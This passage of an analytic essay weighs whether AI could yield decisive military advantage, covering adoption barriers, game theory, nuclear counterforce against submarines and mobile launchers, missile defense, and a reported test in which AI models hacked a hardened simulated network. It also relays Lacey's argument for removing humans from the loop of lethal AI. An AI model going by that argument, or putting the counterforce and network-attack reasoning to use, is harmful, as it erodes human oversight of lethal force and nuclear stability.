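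That milestone means the software works and meets NATO's requirements, not that NATO fights differently. Three months earlier, a NATO vice admiral had told Janes that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." In November the team's director, Colonel Arnel David, said senior commanders supported Maven but a "frozen middle" of officers preferred to stick with PowerPoint, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The Pentagon has a similar problem. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that AI use there was surging in June, but fewer than half of employees used it.

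NATO could adopt Maven quickly partly because the Pentagon had already spent eight years making it useful. Countries that adopt a military technology later can avoid many of the first adopter's mistakes. China cannot buy Maven, but it can see which uses the United States keeps and which it drops.

### Why a perfect strategist would still lose battles

Slow adoption would only delay an advantage. Weisiger argues that the advantage would be limited even for an army that had fully adopted AGI, because the enemy is also trying to win.

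One reason is that a sensible enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern road, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. The attack succeeds if the attacker picks the open road. Game theorists call this matching pennies. If the defender blocks the northern road with probability q, then

chance of success by the northern road = 1 − q

chance of success by the southern road = q

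If the defender tosses a coin to choose which road to block, q is one half and the attacker succeeds half the time on either road. No amount of intelligence can improve those odds, because a fair coin has no pattern to discover. But if a careless defender blocks the northern road 60 percent of the time, an AGI that notices can always go south and succeed 60 percent of the time. An army with a 60 percent chance of winning each of 101 equally important, independent battles has about a 98 percent chance of winning most of them.

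Randomizing protects the defender only if the two sides have comparable options and resources. An attacker with enough troops to use both roads at once always gets through. If there are ten roads and the defender can block only one, the attacker succeeds 90 percent of the time. AGI could create such an imbalance by finding routes the defender did not know about, or by directing enough cheap drones to attack everywhere.

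The defender also has to keep the choice hidden. If the attacker has probability p of discovering which road is blocked, and otherwise guesses, the chance of success is p + (1 − p)/2, or 90 percent when p is 0.8. Better sensors raise p. Speed does too, because an attacker who can see the defenders and change direction before they can move does not need to guess. Weisiger's argument therefore works best when both sides have to commit at about the same time.

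Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The Germans deceived the Allies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had realized this sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. An AGI might have identified the same plan as the best one available, but it would still have been a gamble.

The other reason is that even an attacker with the best possible plan takes heavy losses when breaking through prepared defenses. Modern armies disperse, hide, give up ground to gain time, and fire heavily on any enemy that masses its forces. Suppose there are three ways through a defensive line, and the attacker would lose 50, 40 or 30 percent of its force depending on which it chose. A perfect planner would pick the third and still lose 30 percent. Weisiger makes a similar point about hacking, where AGI might help an attacker most.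 Governments have disconnected many critical systems from outside networks, so even a brilliant hacker may have no way in.

Weisiger concedes that superhuman speed could change this. Drone swarms might overwhelm local defenses, and constant surveillance might leave defenders nowhere to hide. Against an army unprepared for modern war, the gap between the two sides would be wider than it was in Iraq in 2003. Weisiger expects a capable enemy to respond with countermeasures like the jamming and netting used against drones in Ukraine. It would also concentrate its fire on whatever gave the army with AGI its advantage, so that army would need a constant supply of replacements, which again depends on its factories.

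Weisiger observes that many of the benefits of speed would arrive well before AGI. If the leading country is only a few months ahead, its rival might therefore already have most of them. Weisiger also observes that AI would strengthen well-supplied defensive positions. If it helps defenders more than attackers, having more of it would not make conquest easier.

### Lacey's case for removing people from the loop

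James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, expects speed to outweigh all these limits. In *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), he argues that any military will lose if it keeps humans "in the loop", approving each action, or even "on the loop", supervising and able to intervene. In his view, a person would still decide to start a war, but AI would control its first and most decisive battles.

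Lacey imagines thousands of drone swarms attacking at once, with the first waves sent partly to find out what shoots them down. If a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 on the first target, an AI commander immediately reassigns some of the other 9,000. The systems also rewrite themselves as they learn, and might fight ten times as well by the end of the first day. A side that paused for human approval would be destroyed while it waited, so officers would do their work beforehand, by writing a statement of the commander's intent that runs to tens of thousands of pages.

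The argument is strongest when forces must respond within seconds. Nobody can approve each shot at a thousand incoming drones, and even Steckler accepts full autonomy for some defensive tasks, such as intercepting a missile aimed at a city. The argument is weaker when physical limits determine how long an attack takes. A drone flying 100 kilometers at 200 kilometers an hour takes 30 minutes, so waiting a minute for approval adds only about 3 percent to the attack time. In Iran, other factors limited the strikes once AI had sped up targeting.

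Systems that rewrite themselves during a battle would also be running untested software. They would have to learn from whatever the enemy let them see, and Russian and Ukrainian forces already use inflatable decoys and fake bunkers to mislead each other's sensors. Lacey acknowledges that AGI may be brittle in unfamiliar situations. He also concedes that the loser of the opening battles may refuse to give up, or that both sides may run out of drones and missiles first. In either case, the war would return to soldiers on the ground.

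### Which barriers AGI could remove

Proponents' broader reply to the organizational argument is that AGI could do much of the organizing. It could write doctrine, design exercises, process contracts and analyze tests. Each pilot needs months of training, but once one AI system has learned to fly a drone, engineers can copy it to thousands of other drones. The drop from 2,000 analysts to 20 is an early example of AI replacing staff, so that fewer people have to change their habits.

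Lacey thinks arguments about bottlenecks have a poor record, because critics raised the same objections to *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, whose timelines Lacey considers remarkably accurate so far. But those were mostly predictions about AI, and their accuracy would not show that armies will reorganize on the same schedule.

A state could also build new forces around AI instead of changing its old ones. This avoids the frozen middle but relies on unproven technology. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, recalls that in the 1950s the US Army reorganized itself into "Pentomic" battle groups for wars fought with tactical nuclear weapons. The groups were too small for prolonged combat, and the experiment left the Army less ready for nearly a decade. In the 2000s the Army began redesigning its forces around automated and unmanned systems that never matured, and the canceled program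 cost tens of billions of dollars. Plummer does not oppose reorganizing around AI once it is reliable and decisive in combat. A state could reduce the risk by keeping its old forces while it built the new ones, if it could afford both.

AGI would affect Steckler's eight barriers very differently:

| Barrier | What AGI might take over | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Designing better navigation and recognition software | Limits on the power and weight of small drones; enemy deception |
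| Cultural inertia | Work now done by staff who resist change | Commanders who have to trust the system |
| Bureaucracy | Paperwork, contract reviews, coordination between offices | Officials' legal authority to approve or refuse |
| Politics | Very little | Legislators' control of money; public opposition |
| Industrial capacity | Product design and factory planning | Minerals, components and construction time |
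| Testing | Simulations, test design and analysis | Physical trials, especially against a realistic enemy |
| Integration | Training plans, doctrine, managing airspace and radio frequencies | Delivering and maintaining equipment; practice with human units |
| Human oversight | Gathering evidence and recommending decisions | Leaders' choice of how much to delegate |

Leaders could remove some of the remaining obstacles by giving an order. In Iraq in the early 2000s, American pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire, and in Afghanistan in the late 2010s they waited up to an hour. A government could abolish such waits in a day, although Steckler warns that handing lethal decisions to machines would make war more likely. It is harder to order commanders to trust AI. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, an American warship's captain put off installing an AI-based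 update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat.

A country that leads in AI keeps its lead if both sides face the same delays. If it is six months ahead and both countries need two years to put AI to military use, it gets the new capability six months before its rival. But if the rival needs only 15 months, as NATO did with Maven, the rival gets it three months before the leader. Steckler worries that the United States could be slower, because China has invested in the means of spreading technology that America and its allies struggle with most.

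## Whether AI could neutralize a rival's nuclear forces

A military that adopts AI quickly may beat a rival's conventional forces, but the rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To remove that threat, Lalwani said in the 80,000 Hours interview, the leading state would have to destroy the weapons before launch, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or intercept the missiles in flight.

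Fixed targets are the easiest to neutralize. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* describes a secret 1983 American study that found one new type of missile might, under generous assumptions, destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The technical dispute is mostly about mobile weapons.

### Why submarines are hard to find

Missile submarines can stay underwater for months, where radar cannot detect them, so hunters mostly have to listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Increased shipping is also making the sea noisier, and *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming water is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it covered.

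Winter-Levy's main source on submarines is Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) analyzes a hypothetical American campaign against five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in home waters of about 3 million square kilometers. The United States sends ten attack submarines, which are designed to hunt other vessels. Each moves at 10 kilometers an hour and can hear anything within 10 kilometers on either side, so it sweeps 200 square kilometers an hour. The assumptions favor the American submarines, which detect every target within range, have no false alarms, face no interference, and know in advance which fifth of the area each target is in.

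If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. Targets that move can slip into water the hunters have already checked, so the chance of finding each one follows the standard formula for a random search:

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here t is the time spent searching and T is the 63 days a complete sweep takes. After about 180 days, the hunters have a 95 percent chance of having found any given submarine but only a 77 percent chance of having found all five. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 percent.

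By the same formula, AI would have to let the hunters cover the area almost 300 times as fast to give them a 95 percent chance of finding all five submarines within a day. If AI extended their detection range from 10 kilometers to 100, they would still need almost 30 times as many vessels, or much faster ones. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, and simultaneous campaigns against Russia and China would already take 20 of them. American missile submarines are even harder to find because they patrol tens of millions of square kilometers of open ocean.

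Another option is to follow each submarine from the moment it leaves port. Underwater drones could do this in relays, but because the submarine's route isn't known in advance, a replacement has to be nearby wherever a drone runs low on energy. Stefanick calculates that covering 10 million square kilometers would take about 100,000 drones spaced 10 kilometers apart, plus many more in transit or under repair. Doubling the spacing would cut the number of drones to a quarter, but the drones would then need louder signals to cover the distance, and the submarine could hear those more easily.

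Stefanick calls this impractical, and in today's economy it is. But a country in the middle of an industrial explosion could probably build 100,000 drones, given that Binder's model has 20 million robots by about the fourth year. The country would still have to keep the drones powered and repaired, and the rival would notice and try to sink them.

AI can also help hunters distinguish submarines from background noise. A more sensitive detector picks up fainter submarines but also raises more false alarms. If it makes a million decisions an hour, even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 false alarms every hour. Better algorithms reduce this trade-off but don't remove it. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, reviewed quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and concluded that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending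 out sound, improves detection. Sanchez considers the improvement evolutionary and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

The defender can use the same algorithms, often with better data. Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can install fixed sensors, record the local background noise for years, and threaten intruders with mines and aircraft. They also have cheap ways to mislead a hunter that require no AI, such as an underwater loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine.

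Other researchers are less confident that submarines will stay hidden. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) warned in *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of protecting them from new detection technologies might become "insuperable". Asia Times cites a forecast that AI could make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies, and Chinese articles claiming that a new system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Two analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, replied that such a system would need several layers of connected sensors and presumably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were true, an attacker facing five submarines would have only a 77 percent chance of destroying them all, assuming each submarine's survival was independent of the others'. Winter-Levy says a single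 submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

### When the United States could track Soviet submarines

The best evidence against the skeptics comes from the Cold War. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces was far better than most experts believed.

Early Soviet submarine missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to enter the Atlantic through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. The United States placed underwater microphones there to pick up their sound, which can carry for hundreds of miles within one layer of the ocean. Sound slows down as water gets colder with depth, then speeds up again as the pressure rises, so it bends back toward the layer where it travels slowest. The microphones gave only a rough position, but that was enough to direct aircraft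 and attack submarines to the area. In March 1978, the USS Batfish intercepted a Soviet missile submarine in the Norwegian Sea after spy satellites and Norwegian intelligence had warned of its departure.

American submarines sometimes followed a Soviet submarine for its entire patrol. They followed so closely and so often that at least three collided with their targets in 1970 alone.

Outside experts thought no one could secretly trail a whole submarine fleet for long, and the physicist Richard Garwin called it "inconceivable." In the 1950s most analysts at RAND made a similar mistake when they assumed the United States could not find Soviet air bases. Project Wringer had questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union, and its reports included detailed maps of military sites. Public confidence that submarines are safe today also deserves some suspicion, because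 the programs that would prove it wrong are secret.

But Long and Green make a narrower claim than proponents need. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any point in the Cold War, because a successful strike requires more than finding the weapons. The Soviet Union also hardened its silos, put several warheads on each missile and learned to launch within minutes during a crisis. It later moved its missile submarines to protected waters near home, so they no longer had to pass the American microphones. According to Stefanick, Russia's newest missile submarines may be almost as quiet as American ones.

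### What a tenfold speed-up would mean

Stefanick and Sanchez mostly consider technologies that researchers already know about, whereas proponents expect AI to invent others. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes what that could mean for the Columbia class, the 12 missile submarines that the United States plans to build next. If by 2030 AI were making undersea sensing improve ten times as fast, then by 2040 it would reach the level otherwise expected around 2130. Before the last of the submarines was first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its service life.

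Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not predict when it might happen. As one possible route, they suggest that AI might help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make it easier to deploy magnetic sensors sensitive enough to detect a steel hull. They note that nobody has confirmed such a breakthrough.

Even a large improvement in a magnetic sensor's sensitivity may add relatively little range. Far from a submarine, the magnetic disturbance from its hull weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor 1,000 times as sensitive could detect it only about ten times as far away. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the Earth's magnetic field fluctuates. Even after a century of progress in magnetic sensors, finding submarines might therefore still require a very large number of them.

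The scenario is right that the decades a navy needs to replace its submarines are a weakness. If a new sensor could detect submarines by some feature of the hull, the defender could not change that feature quickly. But a navy can change patrol areas, speeds, decoys and jamming much sooner, and AI could speed up research into hiding submarines as well as finding them. The danger is greatest if AI speeds up only one side's research.

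### Hunting missiles on trucks

Mobile launchers are a more promising target for AI. Satellites can detect them at least sometimes, and AI could work through the backlog of images and intercepted signals. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so engineers also have pictures for training image-recognition software. Winter-Levy calls this in many ways a proven use of AI.

Finding a launcher once isn't enough, because it can drive away. In open country, the area where it might be is

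area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

A mobile missile launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometers half an hour after a satellite last saw it. If satellites saw it every five minutes, the area would shrink to at most about 35 square kilometers. If the launcher doubled its speed, the area would be four times as large, though it grows more slowly on a road network because a heavy truck can't go everywhere. In most public models of an attack on mobile launchers, the attacker covers the whole area with nuclear warheads, so a smaller area also means fewer warheads per launcher.

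The main technical work that skeptics cite on mobile launchers is *Hide and Seek*, an MIT doctoral thesis by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher. MacDonald simulated groups of radar satellites and found that tracking launchers would take at least 50 satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. For comparison, Pruet and colleagues put the Pentagon's spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion for 2025 alone. A country whose economy was growing rapidly because of AI could afford such a system.

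Countermeasures are a bigger obstacle than cost. MacDonald found that cheap countermeasures, including some that states already have, would defeat the satellites. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels and under bridges, string netting over roads, or put out decoys. In a 2023 talk, *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald added that other researchers had underestimated how well launchers could survive because they assumed that crews would operate them badly.

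Suppose a state has 50 launchers and 450 decoys, and an AI system correctly identifies 95 percent of each. It would label about 70 vehicles as launchers, including roughly 22 decoys, and would miss two or three real launchers. The attacker could strike those 70 vehicles instead of all 500, which is a big advantage, but a few launchers would still survive.

Geist, the RAND scholar, thinks AI may help the side that hides more than the side that seeks. In Lalwani's summary of the argument, states could use AI to plan deception good enough to offset the attacker's better view of the battlefield. Geist also argues that some of these search problems may be too hard for any computer, however advanced. Winter-Levy is unsure about this second claim. Stefanick also cites Geist's work, but expects AI-generated decoy signals to be an improvement on existing ones rather than a revolution.

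A very large arsenal can partly make up for poor tracking. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, doubted that a proposed American radar system could follow China's mobile missiles continuously, but concluded that their survival was not guaranteed because the United States had so many warheads. China has since built a much larger force. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, Russia and China were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles, and that building more nuclear weapons is one way to offset a rival's better tracking.

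### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale thinks an attacker could avoid most of this problem by striking without warning. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and most missile submarines are in port. Nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons would then be in known locations, and the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. Some of the attacker's weapons could arrive in under ten minutes, while the target's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response.

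The scenario is set in the mid-2030s and does not require superintelligence. By then, AI can do most programming and routine office work and has made satellites and missiles much cheaper to design and produce. Pimpale estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI would need two to five years to prepare, and thinks only the United States or China could do it.

This is probably the strongest version of the proponents' case, because it relies on how states operate their forces today and mostly on existing technology. But a government that feared such an attack could respond simply by keeping more launchers on the road and more submarines at sea, which requires no advanced AI. Pimpale accepts that the attacker's ability to track those forces would then matter again, but expects the attacker's faster research to overcome new countermeasures before the defender could devise more.

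The preparations could also give the plan away, since the attacker in Pimpale's scenario needs an enormous missile defense system to stop the weapons its first strike misses. Pimpale suggests that the attacker might disguise some military satellites as civilian ones, but it would have to keep the secret for years. The preparations would also take two to five years, much longer than the present American lead in AI, so the lead would have to grow or the rival would have to respond slowly.

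### Intercepting what is launched

A missile fired between the United States and Russia or China arrives in less than 30 minutes and travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound. In that time, the defender has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path and put an interceptor in exactly the right place. Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to how well such a defense would work, because it protects small areas from slow, short-range rockets.

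Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting. If the defender fires several interceptors at each missile, and each has an independent chance p of success, then

chance that a missile gets through = (1 − p)^k

where k is the number of interceptors fired at it. With four per missile, about 4 percent get through. The 44 interceptors could then engage 11 missiles, with a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. If AI raised the hit rate to 95 percent, two per missile would be enough, and the same 44 could engage 22 missiles with about a 95 percent chance of stopping them all.

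That would be a great improvement, but decoys could undo it. In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. If every missile released one warhead and ten decoys that the defender couldn't tell apart, 22 objects would come from just two missiles. The interceptors might also share a flaw, in which case their chances of hitting would not be independent and firing more of them would help less.

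AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys, but it would need good data on what the rival's decoys look like, which the rival has strong reason to hide. Winter-Levy adds that the rival could mislead the system by changing how its missiles behave during tests it expects others to observe.

The other approach is to hit missiles while their engines are still burning, when each one is a single bright, slow target that hasn't yet released decoys. But the engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptors would have to be in orbit already, and most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. According to the essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many times that for a modern missile that burns out faster.

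Pimpale proposes putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thinks AI could make them cheap enough for a superpower's defense budget. Stopping one Hwasong-18 missile would take 1,600 interceptors, so the system could stop about 60 launched together from the same area. It could stop fewer missiles of a more modern design. China has about 600 nuclear warheads, so even this system could not stop a full attack. Pimpale intends it to be used after a successful first strike, when it might stop the weapons that remained.

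These numbers depend heavily on the proponents' assumptions about industry. At $1 million each, 100,000 interceptors would cost $100 billion, not counting launches. At $10 million each, they would cost $1 trillion. If they lasted five years, the owner would have to replace 20,000 a year. For comparison, Winter-Levy cites a figure of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

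Winter-Levy thinks the competition between missiles and missile defenses strongly favors the side firing the missiles, and recommends the physicist Laura Grego's work on the subject. That side can launch from unexpected directions, fire many missiles at once, use hypersonic weapons that maneuver in flight, or attack the defenses directly. It also has time to prepare while the defenses are being built, for example by adding warheads. The Trump administration estimated that its Golden Dome missile defense system would take three years to build, a figure that *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers generous.

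Even a perfect defense against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles, and bombers or smugglers could deliver other weapons. AI might help detect these too, but each delivery method would need its own defenses.

### Cutting off nuclear command and control

A country's nuclear weapons are useless if nobody can order their launch. The American command and control system has more than 150 components, including satellites and radars that detect an attack, command posts on the ground and in aircraft, and the links that carry orders. AI might make the mobile command posts easier to find. It would do little against bunkers as deep as 700 meters, because the rock above protects them even if an attacker knows where they are.

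Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to help neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, and Winter-Levy considers it the hardest to assess. An attacker might blind early-warning systems or block the order to retaliate without having to find the rival's submarines.

Isolation offers some protection. Goldstein and Salib point out that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They allow that AI might still find a way into the systems that transmit launch orders. States also send orders through several channels that use different frequencies and software, some of which may not be digital at all. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of blocking each of five independent channels, the chance of blocking all of them is

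0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or about 59 percent. But if all five rely on the same faulty component, one attack could disable them together, and the chance goes back to 90 percent. Redundancy therefore protects a country only if its systems are truly different, and outsiders have no way to check whether they are.

Some countries have also arranged to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may have told the commander to strike back if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders appeared to be dead. Goldstein and Salib think AGI could lead more states to adopt such systems or to let lower-ranking officers authorize a launch. An attacker that cut communications might then set off the retaliation it was trying to prevent. These arrangements don't require advanced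 AI, but they make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely.

The attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because the target might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war. The attacker would have to build a copy, and the copy's accuracy would be limited by how much the attacker knew about a very secret system.

### What the December 2026 cyber test adds

These arguments depend on well-protected networks being hard to break into, and recent tests have weakened that assumption. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in. Both models did original security research to succeed.

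The models have also improved quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Less than eight months later, models beat the hardest network, which OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per attempt. At that price, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000, which is little for a government.

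Some of the test's conditions made the models' task easier. OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. An attacker on a real nuclear network would face people trying to detect it and shut it out.

The models also only had to compromise one company's network, and a failed run had almost no consequences. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have one attempt to disable several separate systems at the same time, some of them not connected to the internet, and would have to keep them disabled long enough to prevent a response. The test did not measure whether a model could do this, and it could not show whether a submarine commander would retaliate after losing contact.

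The result still gives skeptics a reason to rely less on the claim that governments protect these networks unusually well. Their better arguments are that some of the equipment isn't connected or isn't digital, and that some forces can retaliate without orders. Neither argument depends on the quality of anyone's software. Defenders could also use the same models to find and fix their own weaknesses first, but a country that is behind in AI may not have access to them.

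### Combining the three routes

Proponents rarely claim that a single method would be enough to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a first strike, an attack on command networks or a missile defense system would probably not succeed alone, but that the three could plausibly succeed together. The first strike would destroy most of the weapons. The attack on command networks would delay the response by minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to look for the remaining weapons. Missile defenses would then have to stop only a few missiles.

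Suppose a country has 400 missiles. If a rival's first strike destroys 95 percent of them, 20 survive, and if the rival's missile defenses stop 90 percent of those, two get through. Neither the strike nor the defenses are close to perfect, but together they stop 99.5 percent of the missiles. Critics who examine each technology separately can therefore underestimate the threat. Engineers can't determine how many leaders would accept even two nuclear explosions, because that depends on politics.

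The calculation assumes that one failure doesn't make the others more likely, but a single warning could cause all of them. If the rival realized an attack was coming, it could send out its launchers and submarines, change its communications and prepare to fire everything at once. The first strike might then destroy only 70 percent of the missiles, leaving 120. That many could overwhelm the missile defenses. If the defenses stopped only half, 60 would get through.

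The chance of success also depends on the target. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States probably could not neutralize China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. It argues that Russia is more vulnerable in the long run despite its larger arsenal, because Russia has almost no ability to compete in AI. Countries with small arsenals are the easiest targets. A Chinese attack on the United States would be especially difficult, because China would have to use many of its roughly 600 warheads on large areas of ocean to be sure of destroying submarines.

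The essay also suggests that a leading state might get its way without disabling any weapons. It could make many small demands, none of them worth a nuclear war, or use highly persuasive AI to influence the rival's leaders. According to the essay, however, the leaders' own AI advisers would probably limit such manipulation, and nobody can reliably predict which demand would finally provoke a nuclear response.

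Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, describe the same uncertainty from the defender's side. New technologies might let a country watch submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously, but they might also improve deception, communications and warning of an attack. The evidence on submarines and missile defense favors the skeptics unless AI brings both new science and much cheaper production. The evidence on mobile launchers is more evenly balanced, especially in peacetime, and there is too little public evidence on command networks for a confident answer.

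### Which routes need the most new equipment

The routes differ greatly in how much an attacker would have to build:

| Route, from least to most new equipment | What the attacker would have to build |
|---|---|
| Hacking command networks | Very little beyond the data centers that run the AI |
| Destroying mobile launchers | Very little to find them in existing intelligence; 50 or more radar satellites to track them |
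| Destroying submarines at sea | New sensors across the ocean, or about 100,000 drones in Stefanick's example |
| Intercepting missiles | About 100,000 interceptors in orbit in Pimpale's proposal, and thousands more on the ground |

Objections about slow factories and visible construction therefore apply most strongly to missile defense and submarine tracking, and hardly at all to hacking or better analysis of images a government already has. If AI improved very suddenly, hacking and image analysis would be available first. But neither would destroy submarines at sea, so an attacker that wanted to move before its rival noticed would have to leave them largely untouched and hope their crews never received or acted on an order to fire.

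## How certain an attacker would have to be

An attacker that leaves a few submarines untouched has to decide whether it can accept the damage they might do. Two leaders with the same estimate of how many weapons would survive could reach different decisions about whether to attack.

### The chance that nothing survives

Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers. An attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine and a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, which is much better than Stefanick or MacDonald would expect. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that nothing survives is

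0.95¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 0.22

or about 22 percent. Yet on average only 1.5 of the 110 platforms survive: half a submarine (10 × 0.05) and one launcher (100 × 0.01). The attacker can expect to destroy almost 99 percent of the force and still has a 78 percent chance of missing something.

It also matters which weapons the attacker misses, because a submarine carries far more warheads than a truck-mounted launcher. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one submarine survives. If each submarine carried 50 warheads and each launcher carried one, an average of 26 warheads would survive, 25 of them on submarines.

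The outcomes would probably not be independent, and shared causes of failure can change the result in either direction:

| Assumption | Chance that nothing survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes are independent | 22% | 1.5 |
| All submarines share one fate, and all launchers another | 94% | 1.5 |
| The attacker has 99 perfect missiles for 100 launchers | 0% | 1.5 |
| There is a 10% chance that the rival gets a warning | 20% | About 5 |

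In the second row, one sensor system finds either every submarine or none, and another does the same for launchers. Total success becomes much more likely, but there is also a 5 percent chance that all ten submarines survive. In the third row, each launcher still has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but one always survives because the attacker runs out of missiles. The last row assumes that a warning would cut the attacker's chance of destroying each submarine to 50 percent and each launcher to 70 percent, leaving about 35 submarines and launchers in total.

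Proponents can reasonably point to the second row, since a single breakthrough in sensing might expose a whole fleet at once. But an attacker that relies on one breakthrough needs it to have no hidden flaw.

### Two cities or twenty

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether a 78 percent chance of missing something is enough to deter an attacker. On the mutual-destruction view, which Winter-Levy says is dominant among academics, a few surviving weapons are enough. Even if AI let the United States destroy 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the other 10 percent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of this view think trying to threaten a rival's second strike is pointless and dangerous.

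The other view, damage limitation, has long been US policy but has less academic support. Its supporters see an enormous difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. They also think a rival will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit the damage.

A proponent who accepts damage limitation needs much less from AI. Suppose the attacker has the same chance of destroying each of the 110 platforms, independently, and wants to be 90 percent sure of meeting its goal:

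| Goal | Required chance of destroying each platform | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No survivors | 99.9% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| At most 2 survivors | 99% | 1 in 100 |
| At most 20 survivors | 86% | 1 in 7 |

An attacker willing to accept 20 surviving weapons can miss about 150 times as often as one that needs a perfect strike. This probably explains part of the dispute over whether AI could neutralize a nuclear arsenal. Two people who agree on every detail about sensors and missiles could still disagree about whether a strike would work, because they differ on how many surviving weapons an attacker would accept.

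However, the table counts all survivors equally, which makes damage limitation look too easy. Two surviving truck-mounted launchers might destroy two cities, but two submarines could destroy far more. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines, the attacker would need a 99 percent chance against each one. An attacker trying to limit damage could therefore miss some trucks but hardly any submarines, which are harder to destroy.

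Under the break-even formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the decision to strike depends heavily on the expected damage from retaliation. With a 22 percent chance of complete success, a loss of 100 from retaliation and a loss of 1 from the attack itself, victory would have to be worth about 360 to justify striking. If having so few survivors cut the loss from retaliation to 10, victory would have to be worth only about 40. On the mutual-destruction view, that loss would hardly fall.

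There is no established figure for how certain an attacker would have to be. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that unacceptable damage is very hard to define in advance because it depends on the stakes, the leaders and their psychology.

### Would leaders trust a system they can't test?

A leader would also have to believe the estimate. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. To be that certain, the system would have to rule out every decoy and deception. Even a president who believed the claim might not act on it, since that would mean launching hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that ethical and political norms can restrain a leader, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when no other country had nuclear weapons.

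A little arithmetic shows why a more confident AI might not help. Suppose the system puts the chance of success at 99 percent. The president thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this estimate is sound, and that if it isn't, the strike has only a 10 percent chance of working. The president's own estimate is then

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10 ≈ 0.81

If the system raised its estimate to 99.9 percent, the president's estimate would rise by less than one percentage point. It could rise much further only if the president trusted the system more.

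Testing could supply some of that trust. Without firing anything, an attacker could predict where a rival's launchers would be the next day and check the predictions against other intelligence. The attacker would need about 3,000 correct predictions in a row to be 95 percent confident that the system misses fewer than one launcher in 1,000. That might be possible over several years. But the tests would involve peacetime crews who did not expect an attack, and the tests would not cover the rest of the operation.

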